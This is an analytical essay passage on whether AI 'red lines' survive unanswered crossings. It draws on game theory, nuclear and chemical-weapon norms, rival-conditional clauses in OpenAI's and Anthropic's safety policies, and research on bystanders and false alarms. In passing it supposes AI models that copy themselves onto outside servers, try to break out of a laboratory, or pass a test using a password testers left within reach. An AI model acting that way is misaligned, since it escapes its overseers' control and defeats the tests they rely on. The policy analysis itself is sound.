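In the assurance game between two developers, stopping is the better choice for a developer that thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to stop. If each puts this probability at 0.8, stopping is worth 3.2 on average and continuing 2.8, so both stop. Now suppose a third company, which both had expected to stop, releases a self-copying model and nobody responds. If this lowers each developer's estimate of the other to 0.5, stopping is worth 2 and continuing 2.5, so both continue, even though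 the payoffs haven't changed and both would still rather stop together than race.

The estimates can fall this far even if neither developer has given up on the line, because each has to guess what the other made of the crossing. Suppose a rival that treats it as an exception will still stop 80% of the time, while a rival that thinks the line is finished will stop only 20% of the time. If *s* is the probability, in a developer's estimate, that its rival thinks the line is finished, it expects the rival to stop with probability

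0.8(1 − *s*) + 0.2*s* = 0.8 − 0.6*s*.

An even chance lowers this to 0.5. The developer should keep to the line only while *s* is below about 0.22, so a fairly modest suspicion is enough to restart the race.

An issuer repairs a damaged threat by carrying out the next one, but rivals can repair a damaged focal point without the issuer, by showing each other that they still stop at the line. If both developers announce within days that they consider the release a breach and will hold back their own models, *s* might fall to 0.1, which would bring the expected probability of stopping back up to 0.74. Fining the third company might achieve less if each developer still suspected the other of preparing to follow.

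### Exceptions, copies and outsiders

Condemnation works less well when the company that crossed is a serious competitor, because its gains make stopping less attractive to the other developers. If it takes enough customers to cut the value of stopping together from 4 to 3.5, each of the others must be more than 80% sure that its rival will stop, so 74% confidence is no longer enough.

The damage is much greater when a rival follows. In the Hague Declaration of 1899, governments agreed not to use projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas. In April 1915 German troops at Ypres released chlorine from cylinders, which the declaration's wording did not cover. The British used gas themselves that September, and by 1918 it was a routine weapon on the Western Front. After the British attack, each army knew that its enemies no longer treated gas as off limits.

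A crossing by someone outside the rivalry may do little harm to the shared stopping place. In 1995 members of the Aum Shinrikyo sect released sarin on the Tokyo underground and killed more than a dozen people. The attack gave governments no reason to expect gas from each other's armies, because nobody had been relying on the sect's restraint. If a criminal gang built a self-copying model, that would be little evidence of whether the leading AI companies will stop. But the gang could publish its model, which would change what the companies gain by holding back. Developers may also disagree about who counts as an outsider. One company might dismiss a crossing by a small foreign laboratory that its main rival regards as a competitor.

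### The nuclear threshold

Schelling's main example of a line that rests on shared expectations is the one between nuclear and conventional weapons. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, he argued that a small nuclear weapon need not do more damage than a large conventional bomb, and that a shared belief that it is different sets it apart. In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, Schelling (2005) called this convention "an asset to be treasured". Each year without nuclear war added to its value. When President Johnson spoke in 1964 of "19 peril-filled years" without a nuclear attack, Schelling took him to mean that the nuclear powers had built up an investment in non-use, which made any decision to use the weapons far graver.

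Fear of nuclear retaliation does not easily explain every case of restraint. The United States did not use nuclear weapons in Korea or Vietnam, nor did Britain in the Falklands or the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. None of their opponents had nuclear weapons, though some had nuclear-armed allies. Schelling was particularly struck by Afghanistan, where he thought using nuclear weapons to avoid a humiliating defeat "wouldn't even have been thought of".

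The convention had also survived open attacks. In 1953 the American Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, wanted to "remove the taboo", and President Eisenhower approved a document that treated nuclear weapons as no less available than other munitions. Schelling thought that such statements had little effect because a tacit convention exists in people's minds, where it can be harder to destroy than a treaty. People learned more from actions. Through the 1960s the Soviet government denied that a war in Europe could stay non-nuclear, yet it spent heavily on aircraft able to carry conventional bombs. That money would have been wasted if there were no chance of both sides holding back from using nuclear weapons.

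Schelling worried most about a use of nuclear weapons that people might accept. In the 1950s China threatened Quemoy, a small island held by the government on Taiwan. Schelling suggested that Dulles may have seen a superb opportunity in the crisis, because American forces could have used short-range nuclear weapons against an invasion fleet, far from any civilians. America's allies might have approved, and the next government to consider a nuclear attack would have had a respectable precedent. Opponents of the neutron bomb, a small nuclear weapon meant to kill people without destroying many buildings, similarly feared that commanders would be tempted to use it, blurring the distinction that kept larger nuclear weapons out of use. Arms controllers even objected to digging canals with nuclear explosions, because doing so would have accustomed the world to them.

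On this argument, a company would probably do more to end the red line by releasing a self-copying model carefully and reporting excellent results, for example in hunting for intruders on hospital networks, than by releasing one recklessly. A reckless release that caused an obvious disaster could strengthen the line.

Schelling left open whether one use would have destroyed the nuclear convention. "Could that tradition, once broken, have mended itself?" he asked, wondering whether the Soviets would have held back in Afghanistan if President Nixon had used nuclear weapons in Vietnam. Horror at the attack might have renewed the taboo, or the weapons might have proved effective and come to seem ordinary. Much would have depended on how carefully the attacker chose its targets and how other governments reacted. Schelling (2007), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, supported a treaty against nuclear tests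 partly because it would help the world to see any user as "the violator of a hard-earned tradition".

### Is there another line behind the broken one?

People who opposed even limited nuclear use often argued that there was no natural stopping place after the first bomb. If three bombs are acceptable, neither side has an obvious reason to stop at three. With other limits in war, another obvious limit has remained after the first was broken. When Chinese troops entered the Korean War in force, they broke one of the limits on who was fighting. Yet the Americans, according to Schelling, never bombed air bases in China. Chinese aircraft from Manchuria touched down on North Korean airstrips on the way to their targets, so that their raids formally began inside Korea. The border and the ban on nuclear weapons both held because each was a different kind of limit from the one China had broken.

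A fallback line has to be more conspicuous than the line it replaces, because a crossing also leaves fewer rivals willing to stop. In the earlier example, a rival was 90% likely to want to stop somewhere and, if willing to stop, chose the conspicuous line 80% of the time, so it was 72% likely to stop there. Suppose the crossing lowers the 90% to 75%. An equally conspicuous fallback then makes the rival only 60% likely to stop there. To bring that figure back above the required two-thirds, a willing rival must choose the fallback at least 89% of the time.

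Limits on computing power do badly by this standard. The obvious successor to a limit of 10²⁵ operations is 10²⁶, but a developer that has just watched its rivals ignore the first limit has little reason to expect them to respect the second. A capability line has a better successor. Once a company has built a model that can copy itself, rivals could still agree that nobody releases such a model, since a release is a distinct act that outsiders can see. If the company then publishes the model's weights for anyone to download, it is hard to think of a further line that everyone would settle on.

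Naming the fallback in advance would help, because rivals would not have to guess it. But a campaign that announces a fallback also tells developers that it expects to retreat. The campaign might do better to present the limits on building and on releasing as two separate lines from the start, each with its own justification.

### How the ban on chemical weapons survived

Governments have broken the ban on chemical weapons several times, so its history gives some evidence about whether a convention can recover after being broken. The Cold War can't provide that evidence for nuclear weapons because no nuclear attack occurred during it. The chemical weapons ban had already recovered once by 1925, when governments that had gassed each other's soldiers for three years agreed to the Geneva Protocol, which prohibits the use of chemical weapons in war.

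Italy had ratified the Protocol when it began using mustard gas in Ethiopia in late 1935. The Italian government censored reports of the attacks and later excused them as retaliation for Ethiopian atrocities. The League of Nations had already imposed limited economic sanctions over the invasion. It lifted them in July 1936, days after the Ethiopian emperor, Haile Selassie, described the gas attacks to its assembly. The European powers still did not use gas on each other's armies in the Second World War, but Japan used it against Chinese troops, who could not retaliate with gas. This suggests that fear of retaliation accounted for much of the restraint between the better-armed powers.

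The Iran–Iraq war came closer to destroying the ban. Iraq used mustard gas from 1983 and later nerve agents. In 1984, UN investigators confirmed the use of chemical weapons, but the Security Council did not condemn Iraq by name until 1986, and it imposed no sanctions. Iraq's attacks grew, and in March 1988 its forces killed several thousand people with gas in the Kurdish town of Halabja. Iran started its own chemical weapons programme, and by the end of the decade American officials thought that about twenty countries had such weapons or wanted them.

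Governments then reversed this trend. Representatives of 149 states met in Paris in 1989 and reaffirmed the Geneva Protocol, and in 1993 states began signing the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans possession as well as use. Iraq did not use its chemical weapons against the American-led coalition in 1991. The norm may explain little of that restraint, since Schelling believed that a devastating chemical attack on American troops would have tempted the president to reply with nuclear weapons.

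Chemical attacks continued in Syria after the 2013 disarmament deal, but other governments went on treating them as crimes. In 2018 members of the body that oversees the Convention gave it the power to say who had carried out attacks in Syria, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights, the first time they had done this to any member. Western governments blamed North Korea for a nerve agent poisoning in Malaysia in 2017 and Russia for one in England in 2018. Both countries denied responsibility. The United States has also accused Russian troops of using a choking agent in Ukraine, which Russia denies. The line has been crossed repeatedly, but no major army has openly returned to gas as an ordinary weapon.

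In *Norms under Challenge* (2019), the political scientists Nicole Deitelhoff and Lisbeth Zimmermann count compliance as only one sign of a norm's strength, along with whether governments endorse the norm, whether they build it into their laws and institutions, and how third parties react to a breach. In *Things We Lost in the Fire* (2020), they distinguish disputes about how a norm applies from disputes about whether it is valid. Disputes about application can clarify a norm and even strengthen it, but widespread rejection of its validity is likely to weaken it.

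Italy, Iraq and Syria denied their gas attacks or made excuses for them, at least at first. A government that denies using gas implicitly accepts that using it is wrong, so its denial gives other governments no reason to think the rule has changed. Richard Price, who traced the norm's history in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), argued in a 2019 article about Syria that foreign governments still thought of gas as different. They reacted to it with particular outrage, even though conventional weapons killed far more people in the war.

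A violator's excuse is not enough to preserve a norm. In 1915 German officials could argue that the ban on gas projectiles did not apply to cylinders, and their enemies condemned the attack but then copied it. The three later cases also drew some condemnation, however late or weak, but most armies that could have used gas still did not. That continued restraint seems to have mattered most, because each government needed to predict whether others would use gas, and their restraint was direct evidence about that.

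A less encouraging explanation is that armies lose little by giving up gas. Masks and protective suits reduce its effects on soldiers, and a change of wind can carry it back to the attacker. If this is the main reason for their restraint, the chemical weapons ban is weak evidence about lines that require a large sacrifice. AI developers would usually give up much more by keeping a line, since the model that crosses a capability line may also be the one that customers most want.

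### Clauses that depend on what rivals do

AI developers have partly settled in advance how they may react if a rival goes ahead. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy on severe risks from advanced models. When OpenAI announced a new version in April 2025, it said that if another leading developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first rigorously confirm that the risk landscape had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and assess that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

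OpenAI was still using this framework on 1 September 2026, when its *Path to Astra* applied it to the company's newest model and linked to the 2025 announcement. The clause may not last, because OpenAI had said two weeks earlier that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Anthropic used to make a firmer promise. Its original 2023 policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. In the summary of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic committed itself "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risks acceptable. But it wrote in a footnote that if another leading developer passed a capability threshold without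 equivalent safeguards, it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February, was a complete rewrite with an appendix of commitments related to competitors. The appendix in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July, deals with what the company calls highly capable models. These are models that cross its threshold for automating AI research, for example because AI seems to be doubling the rate of AI progress. Anthropic makes two promises to delay:

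- If it has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, it will match or exceed their protections and delay until it can.

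Anthropic also promises to try to match any better safeguard a competitor has adopted if it could do so at similar cost, but not necessarily to delay. It makes no promise about what it will do if a close competitor goes ahead with weak safeguards. It says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix does not cover. It added this remark in April, and Anthropic (2026) describes it as clarifying what was already true in February. The changelog lists no other substantive change to the competitor commitments since then, though Anthropic has twice revised the threshold they depend on.

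The two companies treat uncertainty in opposite ways. OpenAI keeps its requirements unless it can confirm that a rival has released a dangerous system. Anthropic has to delay only if it has good evidence that its rivals are either far behind or all careful. Suppose five competitors each have an independent 90% chance of meeting Anthropic's standard. The chance that all five meet it is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, and Anthropic would still need strong evidence that they had. Rivals who work in secret can therefore release Anthropic from its second promise without crossing a red line.

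### The companies' reasons

Anthropic says the change responds to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful developer will lose its ability to do safety research. The careful developer is like the player in the game who stops alone and gets nothing. OpenAI's clause makes sense for a similar reason, since safeguards on one model prevent less harm when criminals can switch to a rival model that lacks them.

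A conditional promise can also be better for coordination than an unconditional one. Rivals may not believe a company that says it will stop whatever happens, but they can believe one that says it will stop if they do. The clause even gives them a reason not to cross. In the prisoner's dilemma version of the game, a developer earns 5 while it alone continues and 2 once its rival follows. If the rival takes a fraction *f* of the period to follow, crossing is worth

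5*f* + 2(1 − *f*) = 2 + 3*f*.

When *f* is below 2/3, this is less than the 4 that each gets if both stop. So a rival that would quickly follow a crossing can make restraint stable even where a focal point alone could not, provided the developer expects the rival to keep its word and stop if the developer does.

Once somebody has crossed, though, everyone knows from the same clause that the next company may follow. Under its policy, OpenAI would announce that it was lowering its requirements, so other developers would know how it had interpreted the crossing. A public announcement would make it easier to hold OpenAI to account than if it backslid quietly. But unlike a government that denies using gas, OpenAI would be declaring its own step legitimate, and any competitor with a similar clause could cite it.

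The condition about overall risk may not prevent this, because each company judges its own adjustment. Suppose a reckless release raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 3%, and five other companies then relax their safeguards, each adding 0.2 percentage points. Each can reasonably call its contribution small, but together they add one percentage point. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival keeps its safeguards stronger than those of the least careful company, but it also makes OpenAI's minimum depend on what that company does.

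A company may also abandon restraint because it wrongly concludes that a rival has crossed the line. If there is a 2% chance of such a mistake each month, the chance that restraint lasts three years is 0.98³⁶, or about 48%. Requiring rigorous confirmation, as OpenAI's clause does, lowers the monthly risk.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter described how such chains work in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). In his example, one person in a crowd of a hundred will riot unprompted, another will join once one person has, a third once two have, and so on, until everyone is rioting. If the person who needed one example needs two instead, the riot ends with a single rioter. A developer whose policy ignores what its rivals do could break a chain of crossings in the same way. Anthropic's policy took rivals' conduct into account even before the rewrite, because the footnote let it lower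 its safeguards after a careless rival had gone ahead.

Critics have objected to both clauses. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's drew immediate criticism. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary, argued that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" anyway, because it specifies so little about how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi reported that the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin complained that Anthropic had abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow or stop. Anthropic's defenders can reply that the company still faces scrutiny. If it relies on its rivals' conduct to justify going ahead when the industry's overall risk is high, it must publish an analysis of how its protections compare with theirs. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body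 that helps oversee the company, must both approve.

Still, Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it was preparing for "has not yet arisen". It had given up the firmer promise before any rival forced it to, and a rival that read the new policy could lower its estimate of Anthropic's restraint without seeing a crossing. That estimate began to matter more on 10 November 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in a stock market filing that day that it had met the AI research threshold. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, and did not consider its newest released model to have met the threshold.

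Later that month Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. No rival had agreed to do the same. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still called a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might develop more powerful AI first. But he argued that companies copy each other's responsible practices to attract staff and customers, which he calls a "Race to the Top". If he is right, restraint can spread between rivals much as crossings do. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that by staying in the lead Anthropic also induces others to race towards superintelligence. A competitor deciding whether to copy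 the pause must also consider how long it will last, and nothing in Version 3.4 obliges Anthropic to continue it if a close rival releases a comparable model with weaker safeguards.

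## How a red line warns the public, and what an unanswered crossing leaves of the warning

A red line works as an alarm if a crossing makes voters more worried and leads them to press others to act. The public cannot help to keep the line by stopping at it, as a rival developer can, because it has no AI development of its own to stop.

For a red line to warn the public, people who hear of a crossing must treat it as evidence that danger has grown, and it must be common knowledge that reacting is now acceptable. A legislator who already suspects that self-copying models are dangerous may keep quiet because she expects her colleagues to think her hysterical. But if scientists have said for years that the time to worry is when a model copies itself, she can speak more safely once one does, because her colleagues have heard the same scientists and know that she has too. If governments then do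 nothing, the crossing may become less convincing as evidence of danger, she may become less confident in speaking up, or both.

### The smoke-filled room

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire, then let smoke into the room through a vent. Three-quarters of the students who sat alone reported it. When three students sat together, none of whom knew the smoke was staged, someone reported it in only three of eight groups, although it grew thick enough to make them cough. Only 10% of students who sat with two actors pretending not to care reported it.

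At least one student reported the smoke in 38% of the groups of three. If each student had acted independently and been as likely to report it as a student alone (75%), the figure would have been 98% (1 − 0.25³).

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, built an argument about AI on this experiment in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He blames pluralistic ignorance, in which people try to look calm while checking whether others are worried, so they see only calm faces. His earlier essay *Bystander Apathy* also mentions diffusion of responsibility, in which each person hopes somebody else will take on the burden of acting first. Five governments that must jointly exclude a company could easily wait for one another in the same way.

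In a reply to Yudkowsky, Katja Grace (2021) says that Latané and Darley preferred a slightly different explanation, that the calm of the others led people to conclude the smoke was harmless. The difference matters for an AI red line because people who hide their fear still believe in the danger and may act as soon as somebody else does, while people who have decided that the smoke is steam need new evidence. The experiment cannot easily separate the two groups, because both stay seated. Those who stayed said afterwards that they had doubted it was smoke, but people who had been too embarrassed to move might say that too.

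The smoke experiment was also small, and the danger in it was ambiguous. The podcast Skeptoid contrasts it with a study of video recordings from several countries, which found that bystanders usually step in during real public fights and that help is more likely in busier places. The two findings are compatible, since smoke can be mistaken for steam but a fight is easy to recognize. Together they suggest that bystanders hold back mainly when they are unsure what they are seeing. A laboratory's report that a model copied itself in a test is more like the smoke than the fight, because most people can't easily tell whether it signals danger.

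### Could a red line be a fire alarm?

Yudkowsky points out that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke from under a door. He could not recall ever leaving a building because of an alarm when there was actually a fire. People leave anyway, he argues, because the alarm assures them that nobody will think them foolish for leaving. He expects plenty of signs that AGI is coming before anyone builds it, but no equivalent of a fire alarm, because people will be able to dispute every sign.

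The first impressive tasks a machine masters tend to be the ones whose difficulty people had most overestimated. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, observers learned more about how far specialised methods could go in chess than about progress in AI. A sceptic can argue that any later milestone also mainly shows what specialised methods can do at one task. Even the people closest to a technology can misread the signs. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one.

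The milestones once proposed as alarms seem to support him. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* lists chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving, and notes that AI has now reached them without most people concluding that AGI was imminent. It distinguishes these symbolic thresholds from "warning shots", such as an AI trying to break out of a laboratory. By this distinction, crossing a capability line is meant to work as a fire alarm, while crossing a behaviour line is a warning shot.

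People who draw a red line try to get around Yudkowsky's problem by agreeing on what a sign means before it appears. How well this works depends on the condition they choose. Observers could mostly agree on whether a model had copied itself onto an outside server, but not on whether it was "too powerful". Even then, they might dispute whether the copying counted if the model had used a password that the testers left within its reach. The chess problem also remains, because a developer may have trained its model on tasks very like the test, and the model may then pass without being much more dangerous than the last one.

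Grace doubts that even fire alarms work as Yudkowsky describes. She cites a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which a fire alarm also rings, and the people sitting with actors still stay in the room. In another film, people who hear an alarm wait for somebody to tell them what to do. Her evidence is informal and includes Twitter posts, but it is enough to show that an alarm does not always get a group to act. She also argues that if people sometimes ignore alarms, nobody who hears one can be sure that the others take it as a signal to leave. An alarm may therefore fail to create common knowledge even when everyone in the building is privately ready to go.

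In Grace's account, concern usually grows gradually as evidence accumulates, people argue about it, and a few accept the embarrassment of speaking early, which makes it easier for the next person to speak. An alarm can help by giving a cautious person something to point to besides their own judgement. Grace suspects that people find her foolish when she gets up because she smells smoke, but she thinks she would seem reasonable if she were responding to an alarm.

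The 2023 statement on extinction risk, which the heads of three leading AI companies signed, fits her account fairly well. No AI system had just crossed an agreed line, but the statement probably made the subject easier for politicians to raise, because respected people can make a subject acceptable to discuss, just as events can.

If Yudkowsky is right about alarms, a red line loses most of its value as a signal once everyone has seen everyone else ignore a crossing. On Grace's account, the crossing stays on the record, and legislators can still cite it a year later to show that their worry is more than personal anxiety.

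A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay offered a third explanation, that people obey fire alarms largely because schools drilled them to. Another commenter said they normally ignore fire alarms. If the first commenter is right, governments could rehearse what ministers, regulators and broadcasters would do in the first days after a crossing. Participants would know what the others were supposed to do, and would notice if they didn't do it.

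### What silence does to the evidence

Suppose a voter thinks there is a 0.2 probability that AI companies are close to losing control of their models. She believes that a model is four times as likely to pass the copying test if this danger is real, with a probability of 0.8 instead of 0.2. When she hears that a company has released a model that passed, her belief in the danger rises to

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.5.

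Then the five governments do nothing. The voter thinks that officials who see no danger do nothing 90% of the time, but that when danger is real they do nothing only 50% of the time. Their inaction is therefore mildly reassuring, and her belief falls to

(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.36.

She is less worried than she was just after the crossing but more worried than before it. Had the governments acted, her belief would have risen to 0.83. Other voters start from the same 0.5 and read the same silence differently:

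| What the voter thinks of officials | Chance of inaction if the danger is real | Chance of inaction if it is not | Belief after the silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| They nearly always act on real danger | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.10 |
| They act on real danger half the time | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| They do nothing either way | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| They keep quiet about serious danger | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.60 |

Officials' silence weakens the warning more for voters who trust them. The most trusting voter ends up less worried than she was before the crossing, as does any voter who thinks officials would fail to act on a real danger less than 22.5% of the time (a quarter of the 90%).

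The trusting voter may be right, since the governments may have kept quiet because they examined the model and found it harmless. But if they kept quiet because their hospitals depend on the company, she has mistaken a lack of alternatives for a judgement about safety. They could prevent this mistake by giving the real reason. A statement of grave concern does nothing for deterrence, but a voter who believes it will stop treating the lack of punishment as a sign that the model is safe. Unfortunately, ministers have a motive to suggest that there was never much danger, because that is less embarrassing than admitting they left a danger unanswered.

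Yudkowsky's "law of continued failure" would push voters towards the third row of the table. He argues that an institution incompetent enough to ignore a massive, obvious failure will not suddenly become competent at the next one. Voters who accept this learn something about their government from its silence after a crossing, but almost nothing about AI.

A crossing is weaker evidence when the test is less reliable. If a harmless model could pass the test half the time, the crossing raises the first voter's belief only from 0.2 to 0.29. The governments' silence then lowers it to 0.18, slightly below where it started, even though she doesn't trust officials much.

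### When people believe the warning and still keep quiet

The voter's belief could stay at 0.5 without anybody doing anything about it. Return to the legislator who is wondering whether to call for an emergency law. Let *b* be her belief that the danger is real and *a* the probability, in her estimate, that her colleagues will support her. In arbitrary units, speaking up is worth 10 if the danger is real, costs 2 in time and effort, and costs another 6 in ridicule if her colleagues do not support her. She speaks up if

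10*b* > 2 + 6(1 − *a*).

Before the crossing, when her belief *b* is 0.2, she will not speak even if she is sure of support, because she could at best break even. When *b* is 0.5, she speaks if *a*, her confidence that others will support her, is greater than 0.5. When *b* is 0.36, *a* needs to be about 0.74. If the governments had acted and raised *b* to 0.83, she would have spoken even if she expected to stand alone.

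Suppose the red line was well known, so that after the crossing she puts *a* at 0.6 and is ready to speak. She thinks officials never act, so the governments' silence leaves her belief at 0.5. But she sees that nobody else has spoken either, so she lowers *a* to 0.4 and keeps quiet. Her colleagues may have made the same calculation, each taking the others' silence as a sign that they are not worried.

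An alarm fails less visibly when people keep their worry private than when they stop believing the warning. A poll might find that most people thought the crossing dangerous, and a campaigner could reasonably conclude that the warning had worked. Repairing the damage would require making the private worry public, for instance by publishing that poll or getting twenty legislators to sign a letter on the same day. Neither would add evidence about the AI model. As long as people still believe the warning, this damage is easier to undo than a loss of belief.

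### False alarms and true alarms that nobody answered

Officials who issue warnings have long worried that people will stop listening if too many are false alarms. Researchers have studied this closely for American tornado warnings. The US National Weather Service counts a warning as a false alarm if no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) puts the share of false alarms at 74% over the preceding five years.

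In an unanswered crossing, unlike a false alarm, the danger is real and people fail to act on it. After a tornado warning, anyone can tell the two apart within the hour, since a real tornado leaves wrecked houses. With AI, they can look identical for years, because in both cases officials carry on as before and nothing visible happens after the alarm.

The sooner a real danger would cause visible harm, the more a quiet period should reassure people. If a real danger would have a 30% chance of causing visible harm within a year, someone who thought the danger was 50% likely to be real should lower that estimate to about 41% after a year without harm. If the chance of visible harm in the first year were only 3%, the estimate should fall only to about 49%. People who are used to storms, where the harm soon shows, may well treat the second case like the first.

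#### What the tornado studies found

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared parts of the United States and found that tornadoes killed and injured more people where a larger share of warnings had been false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in that share, a typical difference between areas, raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and injuries by 14% to 32%. Trainor and colleagues report a larger figure, 29% to 40%, from Simmons and Sutter's earlier work. But casualties are an indirect measure of whether people heeded a warning, and places with more false alarms may differ in other ways that statistical controls miss.

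Trainor and colleagues asked people what they had done within a month of each storm. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken protective action. But a county's actual record did not predict how many false alarms its residents thought there had been, which makes it hard to argue that people simply keep count and lose faith. They may have picked up their neighbours' habits instead, or the counties may differ in some way that nobody measured. People also disagreed widely about what a false alarm is, and the Weather Service does not tell the public when one has occurred.

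Earlier research on hurricanes and floods, however, mostly found that false alarms did not make people less willing to respond. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), which drew on four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States, found that neither a county's share of false alarms nor its number of warnings predicted whether people said they would take shelter. Those who believed false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to say they would. Survey answers are weaker evidence than what people do in a storm, but the sample was large.

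Experiments avoid the problem of hidden differences between places. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), the psychologists Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn had participants decide each night whether to pay to treat a town's roads against ice or risk a large penalty if the temperature fell below freezing. Those who received advice with many more false alarms followed it less often and made costlier decisions. Small reductions in false alarms made no significant difference, but participants followed the advice more often and made better decisions when the forecast included the probability of freezing.

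These studies suggest that frequent false alarms do some harm, but much less than the fable implies. Americans still take shelter even though about three in four tornado warnings are false alarms.

#### How far this applies to AI

The lesson from LeClerc and Joslyn probably applies best to AI red lines. Scientists who say that a crossing means disaster is coming will look wrong if no disaster follows. But if they say that it raises the yearly risk from 1% to 5%, a harmless year is what they told people to expect, and the warning keeps most of its force.

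Timing is a greater difficulty. Black and Ashley (2011) describe research in which tornado warnings reduced casualties when issued up to about 15 minutes ahead, while longer notice was associated with more deaths than no warning. One possible reason is that people who see no tornado soon after a warning decide it was false. An AI red line may give months or years of notice. If people give up on a tornado warning in less than an hour, they are unlikely to stay alert for that long.

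Forecasters can also reduce false alarms by accepting more missed storms. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, American forecasters had become no more skilful in recent years but had raised their threshold for issuing warnings. This reduced false alarms, but forecasters missed more tornadoes and gave people less time to take cover. A body that draws an AI line at a very advanced capability makes the same trade, and would learn of its mistakes only after the harm had begun.

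Other differences weaken the comparison with tornado warnings. A family can go down to the cellar by itself and loses only a few minutes if the warning was false, but no voter can halt an AI training run alone, and a mistaken halt could cost billions. Tornado warnings are also frequent enough for people to form habits around them, which crossings of AI red lines may never be.

Most importantly, authorities act on tornado warnings. Sirens sound and broadcasters interrupt their programmes whether or not a tornado arrives. The studies therefore measure what people learn when officials take a warning seriously and nothing happens, and offer little evidence about what people learn when officials appear not to care. The students who sat with two indifferent actors may be a better guide to that, and they did far worse than any county in the tornado research.

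### Does every ignored line weaken the next?

People who want AI red lines disagree about this. In early 2026 the risk researcher David Manheim argued on the online forum LessWrong that AI developers had already passed most of the limits once called red lines. He complained that each time, people had argued about definitions after the product was out. In the discussion that followed, he said every line people draw and then ignore makes the next one less useful. He worried that if an AI-assisted chemical attack killed dozens of people, the world would treat it as just one more crossing. He would draw only lines with political force behind them.

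The German novelist Karl von Wendt, who had asked years earlier how developers could decide when to stop, disagreed. He argued that ignoring or redrawing a line is itself a signal, and that abandoning red lines because some have failed would be like abandoning criminal law because somebody committed a murder.

The voter's figures help to show what Manheim's argument depends on. Each crossing multiplies her odds of danger by 4 and each silence multiplies them by 5/9, so an unanswered crossing more than doubles them. Her belief that there is danger is 0.36 after one unanswered crossing, and would be 0.55 after two and 0.73 after three. She would grow more alarmed each time, as long as each crossing was separate evidence of danger.

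Unanswered crossings would calm her instead only if she thought a crossing was less than 1.8 times as likely when the danger was real as when it was not. That could easily happen. She might treat the first few crossings as false alarms because no harm followed, or campaigners might draw so many lines that ordinary progress crossed one every month. Crossings with a common cause also add less evidence than the calculation implies. If three models passed three tests because all of the tests were too easy, the three crossings give her only one piece of evidence.

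Manheim's claim can also be true without any change in her belief. Each unanswered crossing may make people less likely to expect others to react, as it did for the legislator. This seems the more likely way for red lines to lose their effect, because it requires only that people watch each other, as they did in the smoke-filled room.

Von Wendt is right only if people notice the silence, hold it against those who kept it, and remember where the line was. If the five governments change their test from one server to ten a month before a release, voters can learn that the governments probably expected a model to fail the old test, but only if they knew what the old test was. Manheim tells a joke about officials who respond to a falling reservoir by moving the low-water sign further down. The joke also supports von Wendt's view, since a resident who watches them do it learns both that the water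 is low and that the officials would rather not say so. But that knowledge stays private unless a newspaper, an opposition party or a court takes up the matter.

Part of the dispute is over what "red line" means. Von Wendt uses it for something people must not do, such as releasing a model that has failed a safety requirement, while Manheim's example, a chemical attack, is an event that must not happen. A line on conduct is harder to mistake for a false alarm, because someone can break it without causing harm. A driver who runs a red light and hits nobody has not shown that the light was unnecessary. Both men want enforcement, and von Wendt accepts that drawing too many lines and ignoring them makes people numb.

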